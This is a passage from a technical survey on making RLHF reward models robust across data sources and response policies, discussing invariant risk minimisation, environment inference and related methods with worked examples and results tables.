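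| 0.9 | 55.9 / 56.3 / 58.9 | 64.2 / 67.9 / 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 / 53.8 / 53.5 | 64.1 / 67.9 / 68.4 |

At $\rho = 1$, all three models scored below 55% on inconsistent pairs. The adversarial model scored lowest on these pairs, despite scoring highest on consistent ones. A test on held-out pairs from the original distribution would not have revealed this failure. At $\rho = 0.9$, where a tenth of the pairs had the other objective, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points on inconsistent pairs, compared with one point for the base model. The adversarial architecture helped only when the data contained some evidence about the combinations missing at $\rho = 1$.

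Public preference datasets normally have $\rho = 1$, because each has its own prompts, responses and labellers. For example, the Reddit users whose votes label SHP did not judge UltraFeedback's responses. A model that takes the source as an input can therefore fail to separate a source's labelling rule from its typical text. One remedy is to have a language model label some SHP pairs by UltraFeedback's written standards, although this would not show how Reddit users would vote on UltraFeedback's responses.

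The experiment gives limited support for the third approach. The added labels are artificial, and the language model's features stayed fixed. Every model was also given the objective, so the results do not show how much this improves on ordinary pooled training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test IRM or V-REx. They note that data from several environments may allow reliable learning under weaker assumptions than theirs, but leave that case to future work.

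### A shared direction and a residual for each source

A reward model could keep a common core and add a correction for each source. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar design for finding concepts inside language models. A concept such as "this request is harmful" often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal features. But a direction learned from plain harmful requests may fail on harmful requests disguised as role-play. This can happen because the direction picked up a spurious cue, which an invariance penalty addresses, or because the model represents harm differently in the two settings, which the penalty does not address.

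Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns one shared direction $w_0$ and, for each environment, a residual $w_e^{\perp}$ at right angles to it. Applied to a reward model, with $\delta$ again standing for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, the margin in source $e$ would be

$$m_e = \hat w_0 \cdot \delta + \hat w_e^{\perp} \cdot \delta,$$

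where the hats mean that each direction has length 1. CARE trains both parts together on the ordinary loss. A second loss requires the residual to predict the label on its own, which keeps it from becoming uninformative. An optional IRM or V-REx penalty applies to the shared direction alone, so the whole predictor need not be invariant. For a known environment, CARE can use both parts, and for an unknown one it uses only the shared direction.

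Karlekar and colleagues tested the method on grammatical number, harmful requests and toxic text. When the link between labels and environments shifted, it measured concepts more accurately than single-direction baselines, including IRM and V-REx. None of these tasks involves preference pairs, and applying the design to reward models raises at least three difficulties.

The residual cannot correct for unequal noise, because a noisier source needs the shared direction at a smaller scale and the residual is at right angles to that direction. A reward model would also need a separate scale for each source. Nor does the residual separate real criteria from spurious cues. If Reddit voters reward length because longer comments explain more, the residual for SHP should include length, but it would include length equally if the link were an accident of data collection. Finally, the shared direction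 depends on which sources the developer includes. The proof that CARE recovers the right directions assumes that the environments' deviations average to zero. With three helpfulness datasets and one harmlessness dataset, the shared direction would probably lean towards helpfulness.

Other designs do not need a source label. *MiCRo* treats the data as a mixture of $K$ groups of labellers, each with its own Bradley-Terry model:

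$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

The weights $w_k(x)$ depend on the prompt, and the developer chooses $K$ in advance. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to simulated robots. Four expert networks score each movement, another network sets each expert's weight, and an extra loss term discourages the model from relying on one expert. PrefMoE had the best average result in all three groups of tasks, although no method was best on every task. Weights that depend only on the prompt are of little use if two groups of labellers disagree about the same prompt. Where the prompt reveals the objective, such weights can also learn the same shortcut as the models at $\rho = 1$.

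Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model but have it predict a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that hidden criteria may conflict. On HH-RLHF, their method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without knowing the objective behind each comparison. Giving a lower value to responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model less likely to favour responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training.

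An in-context reward model instead infers a new person's preferences from a few of their choices, supplied with the pair to be judged. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a simplified version, a single-layer transformer that applies a fixed linear rule to a summary of the examples. They proved that this model can remain wrong about an unseen person even with unlimited examples. They removed this bias by adding the time the person took to decide, since quick choices tend to signal strong preferences. Ordinary logistic regression on that person's choices would recover their preferences, given the same known features and enough varied pairs, so the bias comes from the simplified model rather than from binary labels as such.

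### What these models need, and what they leave open

A model with source-specific parts needs a source label or example choices to score a response, and a new user's prompt comes with neither. The developer can use only the shared part, which is again a single score function, or assign the user to a known source, which may be the wrong one. Collecting example choices from every user takes time, and when users write their own prompts, the prompts are again linked to their objectives.

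The training data must also let the model tell apart the criteria it is supposed to represent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback in which instruction-following counted for three quarters of the reward and truthfulness for one quarter, and varied the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model correctly ranked 67.8% of similar unseen pairs but only 59.7% of pairs in which the two qualities conflicted. A model trained on data with no correlation correctly ranked 64.5% of the conflicting pairs. A developer would therefore find it hard to give truthfulness more weight using the usual data.

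Even a perfect model of every source would not determine which standards a deployed assistant should follow. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response, so the developer has to choose one source or combine several. A developer who follows UltraFeedback's standards may still get useful features from SHP, but one who wants to serve both Reddit users and Anthropic's crowdworkers must decide whose preferences to follow when they conflict. Pooled training weights the sources by dataset size, and an invariance penalty drops whatever varies between them. With a source-specific model, the developer has to make the choice explicitly.

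### Replies from the invariance side

A developer can apply IRM only to sources that share a criterion, for example by leaving out the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. This makes a shared labelling rule more plausible, but the developer then needs another way to prevent harm, because Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also found disagreements within single datasets, which suggests that a source with only one criterion may not exist.

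Correcting for noise is more promising where the flip rate is known. In the noise example, suppose labellers in both sources would choose the better response 90% of the time, but a quarter of the first source's labels then flip at random, which lowers its rate to 70%. The developer can build these flips into the predicted probability, as in the formula for $P^e$. A margin of $\ln 9$ (2.197) then fits both sources, and the IRMv1 penalty on quality falls to zero.

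V-REx needs a different correction because the noisier source still has a higher loss (0.611 against 0.325), which gives a penalty of 0.020. The correction replaces the ordinary loss on a pair, $\ell(m)$, with $1.5\,\ell(m) - 0.5\,\ell(-m)$ in the noisy source. This makes the expected loss equal to what it would be without the flips, so the two risks match.

The flip rate is hard to estimate because labels that agree with quality 70% of the time could come from random mistakes or from labellers who consistently reward something else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' inconsistency systematically pushed ratings in particular directions. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Cleaning the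 labels can therefore change what they reward as well as how noisy they are.

The remaining option is to match features across sources instead of risks. Noise still affects a penalty that compares the average feature difference between preferred and rejected responses, because flipped labels change which response counts as preferred. For a feature of size 1, this average is $2q-1$, and its variance across the two sources is 0.04 for the quality cue but 0.01 for the length cue from the earlier example. A penalty that compares the features of all responses, regardless of which one won, is unaffected by flipped labels. But it cannot detect that length predicts preference in 90% of pairs in one source and 80% in another if lengths have the same distribution in both.

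Matching without preference labels is better suited to removing features that identify the source or objective, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model. On inconsistent pairs, that model beat the multihead model by 2.6 points at $\rho = 0.9$, where each objective covered some prompts of both types. It fell 0.3 points behind at $\rho = 1$, where each objective covered only one type.

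## What should count as an environment: datasets, batches, topics or inferred groups

A developer can group the same preference pairs by dataset, by collection batch, by topic, or by how an earlier model ranked them. The penalties described so far require a grouping chosen in advance, and that choice determines which cues they remove.

### Two conditions for a useful grouping

Let $S$ be a spurious cue such as length, $C$ the differences between two responses that decide the labellers' choice, and $L$ the label. A useful set of environments meets two conditions:

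$$P(L \mid S, e) \ \text{changes with } e, \qquad P(L \mid C, e) \ \text{does not.}$$

The causal argument for IRM assumes two conditions. The reliability of spurious cues must differ between groups, because the penalty can't detect a cue that is equally reliable in all of them. The labelling rule must also stay the same across groups, so that the penalty does not fall on features that really decide the choice. A developer who chooses the grouping can try to satisfy both conditions.

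For a known cue such as length, the first condition is easy to check by counting how often the longer response wins in each group. Checking the second requires labellers from one group to judge pairs from another. A developer can arrange this if the labeller is a language model that is still available, but not for Reddit votes from years ago. Refitting the reward model's last layer on each group shows whether the groups differ, but not which condition is responsible.

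Grouping by something settled before the labellers choose, such as the prompt's source, is safer than grouping by something that depends on their choice. The HH-RLHF interface let workers say how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences. Splitting the remaining pairs by strength would put clear cases in one group and close calls in the other. Quality would then predict the label better in the first group, and both IRMv1 and V-REx could penalise reliance on it.

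### Whole datasets and collection batches

Whole datasets probably meet the first condition. For example, the length gap between preferred and rejected responses is much larger in SHP than in HH-RLHF, so length is unlikely to predict preference equally well in both. But datasets probably fail the second, since crowdworkers, Reddit voters and GPT-4 reward different things.

Prompts, responses and labellers also change together, so any difference between datasets is hard to interpret. Length may be a stronger cue in SHP because Reddit users like long comments, because their questions need longer answers, or because people who write long comments tend to know more. Only the first explanation involves a different labelling rule, but the preference pairs alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

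The collection batches within HH-RLHF differ in fewer ways. Workers had the same task in all three batches of helpfulness data, and the main difference was which models wrote the replies, so grouping by batch is close to grouping by response policy. Batches are of little use for splitting the harmlessness data, because nearly all of those comparisons are in the first batch.

The labellers also changed somewhat. At one stage, 20 or so workers had supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which of them to keep by the quality of their writing, without checking how well they judged replies, and hired others through a second platform. They expected that worker quality had improved over time, and suspected that experienced workers, whom they discouraged from repeating themselves, moved on to more unusual conversations.

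Even with a fixed labelling rule, later batches could be harder to predict. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, their reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Better replies are harder to tell apart, and their scores are closer together. If later models wrote better replies, the reward model would have a higher loss on later batches. V-REx penalises differences in loss between batches even when the model is calibrated on every batch, so IRMv1 seems the better choice when batches are the environments.

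### Topics within one dataset

Stanford NLP's *SHP* is already divided by topic, with a separate folder for each forum, including baking, cooking, medical questions and anthropology. Each row also records the posting times and scores of the two comments. In an example from a copy of the dataset card on DagsHub, two answers to a question about raspberries were posted two seconds apart, and the later one scored 340 against 166. A developer could group SHP by forum or by date without collecting more data. Grouping by score would be a mistake, because the scores determine the labels.

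Forums share a voting mechanism, so they are more likely than separate datasets to share a labelling rule. Readers may still value different things depending on the subject. Someone with a collapsing cake might want a quick fix, while someone with a medical question might want caution and a full explanation. Length would then legitimately predict preference better in the medical forum, but the invariance penalty would discourage the reward model from using it. Small forums may also have noisier labels because fewer people vote.

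A developer could use only similar forums, such as baking and cooking. This helps with the second condition but probably hurts the first, because similar forums are likely to have similar spurious cues. The same trade-off applies to any grouping by subject. Topics have one practical advantage over datasets. With 18 forums, a developer could train on 12, choose $\lambda$ on three others and keep the last three for the final test, but three datasets are too few for such a split.

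Of the documented splits, grouping UltraFeedback's prompts by their six source instruction datasets is the most likely to keep the labelling rule fixed, because GPT-4 judged all the responses by the same standards. But if GPT-4 favours longer answers whatever the prompt, length may predict its preferences equally well in all six groups, and no invariance penalty would remove the bias. Exposing it would require a second judge with different preferences, but then the labelling rule would differ between groups.

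### Inferring groups from a model's mistakes

When no recorded split varies the right cue, a developer can try to infer one. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two groups. Adjust these probabilities until the frozen model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible, then use them to assign every example to a group.
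3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariant learning method, using the two groups as environments.

The second step of EIIL finds the grouping in which the reference model looks least invariant. For a reward model, this grouping separates the pairs that the reference model ranks correctly from those it ranks wrongly. Pair $i$ contributes the slope $m_i(\sigma(m_i)-1)$ to the penalty. This slope is negative if the reference model ranks the pair correctly ($m_i>0$) and positive if it ranks the pair wrongly ($m_i<0$). Creager and colleagues divide each group's total slope by the size of the whole dataset, so moving a pair between groups changes the two totals by equal and opposite amounts. The penalty is therefore largest when one group has all the negative slopes and the other has all the positive ones.

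This helps if the reference model relies on a spurious cue. If it always favours the longer response, the first group contains the pairs in which the longer response won, and the second contains those in which the shorter one won. Length then predicts the preferred response in opposite directions in the two groups, which is the strongest contrast an invariant method could have.

EIIL worked well on image and text classification. On Coloured MNIST, it reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, while IRM reached 65.5% with them and pooled training reached 13.8%. The difference between EIIL and IRM is about as large as the variation between runs.

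In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, the background (land or water) usually matches the type of bird. EIIL raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, while a method given the true groups reached 84.6%. In CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with known groups. However, Creager and colleagues tuned the methods on CivilComments using worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

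### The same pairs under different groupings

The earlier example with sources A and B, where length is the stronger cue but quality is the stable one, shows how much the choice of grouping matters. Suppose half the prompts in each source are factual and half are creative. Quality agrees with the label in 85% of factual pairs and 65% of creative ones, and the two cues err independently. The table gives the V-REx penalty for a model that uses only one cue, with the margin set to the value that pooled training would choose.

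| Grouping | Length agrees | Quality agrees | Penalty on length | Penalty on quality | Cue that a strong penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 85% / 85% | 75% / 75% | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Source A / source B | 90% / 80% | 75% / 75% | 0.0075 | 0 | Quality |
| Factual / creative prompts | 85% / 85% | 85% / 65% | 0 | 0.012 | Length |
| Length model right / wrong | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Quality |
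| Quality model right / wrong | 85% / 85% | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.30 | Length |

If the environments are random halves of the data, the penalty has no effect and the model uses length, as it does in pooled training. Grouping by topic is worse, because a strong penalty would stop the model from using quality. Grouping by the length model's errors gives a penalty 100 times larger than grouping by source does.

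That grouping would help even without a penalty. If both groups count equally, length predicts the label correctly half the time on average, which is no better than chance, while quality still predicts it correctly 75% of the time. This may explain why EIIL's groups also work with simpler methods such as Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss. Creager and colleagues used that combination for Waterbirds and CivilComments.

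The last row shows how EIIL can fail. A reference model that relies on quality makes mistakes where the labels are noisy, so EIIL separates clean labels from noisy ones. Quality then looks unstable and length looks stable, the opposite of what the developer wants.

Creager and colleagues demonstrated this failure by changing the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 85% of training images on average. With more than 20% of labels flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so the reference model learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than pooled training. Below 10%, the reference model learned the digits' shapes instead, and EIIL failed while pooled training did well. With a reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise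 level.

Preference data is likely to cause the same problem. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF, so many of the pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly in that dataset are probably ones that people disagree on. A developer could have new labellers judge a sample of the wrongly ranked pairs. If they mostly confirm the original labels, the reference model was probably relying on a cue. If they often reverse them, the group contains a lot of noise or differences in taste.

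The reference model should ideally learn the cue and little else. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model, and Creager and colleagues suspect that models learn easy features such as background colour first. Stopping early also leaves some errors to group by, whereas the fully trained model had 100% training accuracy. Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, instead train a second reference model on the larger of the two inferred groups and infer the groups again. If the first model relied mostly on length, length is even more reliable in that group, so the second model should rely on it more. But if the first model relied on quality, repeating the process would presumably strengthen the wrong contrast.

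Inferred groups can also help choose hyperparameters. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) applied EIIL to validation data and chose the settings with the best accuracy in the worst group. On datasets with a spurious cue, the two inferred groups differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points in the share of examples where the cue was misleading. This method might help a developer choose $\lambda$, since ordinary validation favours values near zero. With noisy preference labels, though, the worst group may consist mostly of pairs in which the worse response was labelled as preferred, and high accuracy on those pairs would be a bad sign.

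### Groups inferred during policy training

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced inferred groups to RLHF in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They believed theirs was the first use of group invariant learning in reinforcement learning. They applied it to the policy, the language model that writes the responses, and trained the reward model in the ordinary way, for a single pass with the pairwise preference loss.

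During reinforcement learning, a small classifier assigned each response to one of two groups and learned to make the groups' average returns as different as possible. (The return is the total reward for a response.) The policy then learned to raise the overall average while reducing the variance between the groups:

$$\max_\theta \ \min_\phi \ \ \bar R(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta,\phi),\,R_2(\theta,\phi)\big).$$

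Here $\theta$ are the policy's parameters, $\phi$ are the classifier's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula simplifies the procedure, which updated the policy and the classifier in turn and used separate coefficients for their variance terms. Zheng and colleagues also made the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model stronger for responses that probably belonged to the high-return group.

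They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the new method and compared it with a version trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a fixed drift penalty. GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to harmful prompts in 40.4% of comparisons and PPO's in 25.9%, with ties in the rest. The figures were 29.5% against 6.7% for requests for help, and 34.1% against 17.7% for summaries. Human judges gave similar results. On harmful prompts, the method had no advantage over DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs (29.6% against 29.5%).

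Grouping accounted for much of the gain. Without it, the method led PPO on harmful prompts by only 31.1% to 30.1%. The penalty also had to be weak. The main results used $\beta = 0.01$, and at $\beta = 1$ the method lost to PPO on harmful prompts and summaries.

These results provide little evidence about whether invariance improves a reward model. The reward model stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy's target still included any spurious cue the reward model had learned. Differences in return are also a poor basis for defining environments, because the overall level of a prompt's scores is arbitrary. The classifier could separate cooking questions from legal ones, and the policy would then have to even out a difference in return unrelated to quality.

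### When the groups stop matching the model

EIIL fixes its groups before the final model starts training. As the final model's features change, the reference model's errors may no longer show which cues the final model is using. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, try to avoid this mismatch by taking the groups from the model they are training.

ProME first trains a classifier on the pooled data for a few passes. It then measures how much closer each example's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. Examples below the median go into one group and the rest into the other. Training continues from the same point with both IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. Preference pairs have no fixed classes because the order of the responses is arbitrary, but the reward model's margin could replace this measure.

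On Waterbirds, Wang, Li and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% with groups inferred from the model being trained and 69.0% with groups from a separate, frozen model. Removing the invariance penalties from the first version lowered its worst-group accuracy to 73.0%. The source of the groups and the penalties therefore both seemed to matter, but each version was run only three times, and results varied by several points between runs.

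These groups can still go out of date, because standard ProME sets them only once, after the initial training. The comparison therefore supports taking groups from the same training run, but it does not show that they need regular updates. A median split also weakens the contrast between the groups when few examples contradict the cue. In the length example, 15% of pairs contradict it. Even if all of these fell in the lower half, length would still agree with the label in 70% of the pairs there, compared with 0% in the group of errors that EIIL would find.

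The advantage disappeared when Wang, Li and colleagues refitted the last layer on validation images, giving equal weight to each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.3% with groups from the model in training, 90.6% with groups from the frozen model and 90.7% without the penalties. All three models had the features needed to recognise the birds, and the main problem was how the last layer weighted them. The same refitting might help a reward model, but the developer would need validation pairs labelled by whether the cue favours the preferred response. Developers can label pairs this way for length or formatting, but not for a cue that nobody has identified.

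## The response policy as an environment

A developer can also group preference pairs by *response policy*, the language model or mix of models that wrote the responses. Of all the groupings, this one is the most likely to keep the labelling rule constant, because the same people can judge responses from a weak model and a strong one. It also matches how developers use reward models. A language model trained against a reward model becomes a new response policy, and the reward model must score its responses without having trained on them.

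Policies differ enough to matter for reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps than Qwen models. It also cites evidence that reward model accuracy is highly sensitive to changes in the responses.

### Why the labelling rule can stay the same

If policy $\pi_e$ writes both responses independently, the probability of a prompt, a pair and a label $L$ is

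$$P^e(x,y_1,y_2,L) = p(x)\,\pi_e(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_e(y_2\mid x)\,P(L\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

Only the two middle factors depend on the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this to adapt a reward model to a new policy without new labels. The method divides the probability of a labelled pair under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The last factor cancels, and the remaining ratio depends only on the two language models.

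The labelling rule can stay the same across language models even if labellers differ in ways the reward model can't observe, such as medical expertise. If the language model sees only the prompt the labeller wrote, its response to a given prompt doesn't depend on the labeller's expertise, so changing the model doesn't change the average labelling rule. This argument fails if the language model has information that the reward model lacks, such as a stored profile of the user.

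It also fails if the labellers change along with the models, or if the same labellers change their standards as they see better responses. Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between some models than in earlier work. They thought the main reason was a change in how they sampled responses, but also suggested that labellers' expectations had shifted because they had chatted mostly with better models. A developer can reduce this risk by collecting judgements on old and new models during the same period, in random order.

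### Data that allow this grouping

*Leftover Lunch* (2023) lists four subsets in the released version of HH-RLHF. One covers harmlessness, and the other three correspond to the stages of helpfulness collection. These stages form a useful sequence because each used more heavily optimised policies than the last. But a single stage can include several policies. Near the end, Bai and colleagues often ran several RLHF models at once, including models trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

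UltraFeedback is closer to a randomised experiment, because Cui and colleagues drew the models for each prompt at random and used GPT-4 as the judge throughout. If each combination of two models from the pool of 17 is an environment, there are 136 environments, with an average of about 2,500 response pairs each. The labelling rule may still vary a little, since GPT-4 was also in the pool and may judge its own responses differently. It also graded four responses together, so a response's grade could depend on the other three.

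PRISM also records which model wrote each response, but its users wrote their own prompts and the dataset is much smaller. Community Alignment uses a single model, so it provides only one environment.

### Pairs from one model and pairs from two

When different models write the two responses in a pair, knowing which model wrote which response helps predict the label. Reward models trained on PRISM learned this cue, and treating each combination of models as a separate environment may not remove it.

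Suppose a reward model ignores content and gives every response from model A a score of 2, from B a score of 1 and from C a score of 0. If A beats B in 73% of pairs, B beats C in 73% and A beats C in 88%, these scores predict the win rates exactly.

| Models that wrote the pair | First model wins | Loss | IRMv1 slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 0.582 | 0 |
| B and C | 73% | 0.582 | 0 |
| A and C | 88% | 0.365 | 0 |
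| A and A | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

The IRMv1 penalty is zero because the reward model is calibrated in every environment. This is a realistic danger because a single number per language model often predicts win rates well. Bai and colleagues compared their models using Elo ratings, which work this way. One point of reward score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

V-REx would detect the cue, with a penalty of 0.014 across the four environments. But it would also penalise a reward model that judged quality correctly, because the better response is easier to pick when it comes from a much stronger model than the other response.

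A better safeguard is to include pairs in which the same model wrote both responses. On these pairs (last row of the table), the reward model that relies only on model identity does no better than guessing, so testing on them would expose it. They also resemble the responses in reinforcement learning, which all come from a single policy. UltraFeedback has no such pairs, because the four responses to each prompt always come from different models. HH-RLHF may have some, but its subset names do not show whether the two replies in a pair come from the same model.

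### When pooled training is already enough

If only the responses change across environments, a flexible enough reward model doesn't need an invariance penalty, because pooled training and IRM converge on the same predictor as the amount of data grows. The same is true of any shift that affects only the inputs.

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for decisions such as choosing a drug dose from a patient's records. Pooling the data gives the best worst-case decisions if the observed variables explain every difference in outcomes between environments. Invariance matters only when an unobserved variable also affects the outcome.

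In one of their examples, a hidden quantity $U$ determines which of two actions is better. The decision-maker sees only

$$X = \gamma_e U + \text{noise},$$

where $\gamma_e$ depends on the environment. If $\gamma_e$ is 1 in training and −1 in the test, a rule based on $X$ will tend to choose the wrong action. For a reward model, $U$ could be whether a response is correct, $X$ how confident it sounds, and $\gamma_e$ how closely a policy's confidence tracks its accuracy. Correctness is not strictly hidden, because it depends only on the text and the facts. But for a reward model that can't check the facts, it works like a hidden variable. If the reward model favours confidence, reinforcement learning may produce a policy that sounds confident whether or not it is right. Its $\gamma_e$ would then be close to zero.

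Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that the best invariant rule has the best worst-case result if, among other conditions, the possible environments include ones where $X$ carries no information about $U$. They tested their method on records of about 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose varies widely. They grouped 21 research centres into four environments, roughly matching continents, and held out each in turn. The invariant method did about as well as ordinary ones. When they hid two genetic factors and added a feature whose link to those factors varied between environments, the invariant method did better in most tests, though in one of the four it failed to discard the misleading feature.

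A reward model's limited capacity matters for the same reason a hidden variable does. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting of the model's parameters matches human preferences exactly. The best approximation for one policy's responses may then be a poor one for another's, even with unlimited data. More parameters might fix this if the difficulty is judging whether responses are accurate, but not if the problem is the Bradley-Terry model itself.

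For example, suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses $a > b > c$, while the other 40% rank them $b > c > a$. If a policy generates only $a$ and $b$, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score $a$ higher, because $a$ wins 60% of the time. If another policy generates all three equally often, $b$ wins 70% of its comparisons against different responses and $a$ wins 60%, so the model scores $b$ higher. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, even when the labellers stay the same. A model that took both responses as input could predict all three win rates, but reinforcement learning usually needs a single score for each response.

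Limited data is a weaker reason to add a penalty, because neither IRM nor pooled training has a clear advantage with small samples under this kind of shift.

### Experts as environments in robot control

Outside language models, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies an IRM penalty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. The source of the behaviour serves as the environment. The paper assumes that all the experts pursue the same goal but have different habits, and that pooling their demonstrations can make a habit look like part of the goal.

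They added the IRMv1 penalty separately for each expert. In the simplest version of their method, it equals

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert } e}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi] \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\varphi$ are the learned features of a path. The penalty is therefore large when the paths that the learned reward predicts differ, on average, from those the expert took.

In a small grid world, three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, with far more demonstrations of one route than of the others. In a visual comparison of reward maps, the pooled reward overfitted these paths, while the reward with the penalty reflected all the routes.

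The second test used five simulated walking robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, changed the robot's physical properties and trained a new controller on that reward. The table gives the average true reward for the runs that used a reward-learning method called AIRL and changed the robot's body mass. The smoothness penalty, a common way to prevent overfitting, does not compare experts.

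| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across three reward-learning methods, the invariance penalty had the best average in 14 of 15 comparisons, though some of those leads were far smaller than the variation between runs. For walker, hopper and half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty gave most of the improvement in this table, so much of the benefit may come from regularisation in general. The team also chose penalty strengths separately for each robot, and they say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to choose them.

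The results support the idea that a reward can transfer better when training keeps data sources separate. But the experiment used no preference pairs, and it varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to trained controllers. This variation is much simpler than the differences between language models.

### Adapting the reward model to a new policy

A developer who already has responses from the new policy can adapt the reward model to them instead of looking for one that suits every policy. MetaRM, introduced in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), does this without new labels. It addresses a problem that Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *MetaRM*: as reinforcement learning proceeds, the reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt, so it provides less guidance.

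For $k$ responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ that the current policy writes to a prompt, MetaRM measures how far apart the scores are:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i)-r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big).$$

Each training step first moves the reward model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases $J$, giving temporary parameters $\theta'$. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary preference loss at $\theta'$ and uses it to update $\theta$. In effect, the method spreads the scores out and uses the old preference pairs to correct the result.

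Dou and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They alternated between updating the reward model and training the language model, always with the original preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's, and the rest were ties or losses.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
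|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 64 | – |
| Helpfulness | 39 | 62 | 73 | 67 | – |
| Summaries | 51 | 55 | 67 | 78 | 72 |

The best rounds also beat ordinary PPO, by 65% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 15% on harmlessness. Dou and colleagues did not report results for several rounds of PPO with an ordinary reward model, so the extra training may account for part of this gain. The drop in the last round is small for a test of 100 prompts, but it occurred in all three tasks, and human evaluation also showed it. On the dialogue data, the reward kept rising in the fourth round while the win rates fell.

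Nothing in $J$ indicates which response is better. If a policy's responses differ mainly in length, a stronger preference for long responses increases $J$. The old pairs can correct this only if they include enough where the shorter response was preferred. MetaRM may therefore strengthen a spurious cue that an invariance penalty is meant to remove.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, also use unlabelled responses. They train the reward model so that a second network cannot tell whether the reward model's features come from labelled source data or unlabelled target data. If the target data come from a new policy, this training could remove information about that policy's style from the features. But if the new policy writes better responses, the training could also remove information that shows they are better.

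Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old pairs. A pair counts for more if the new policy would write both responses more often than the old one did:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The method retrains the reward model with these weights at intervals during reinforcement learning. It worked better than PPO and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. It needs the probabilities that the old policy gave its responses, which a developer using someone else's preference data may not have.

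Some of a reward model's adaptation to one policy carries over to another. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model updated with data from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then used to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Mistral's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was up to 4.8 points higher than with the original reward model.

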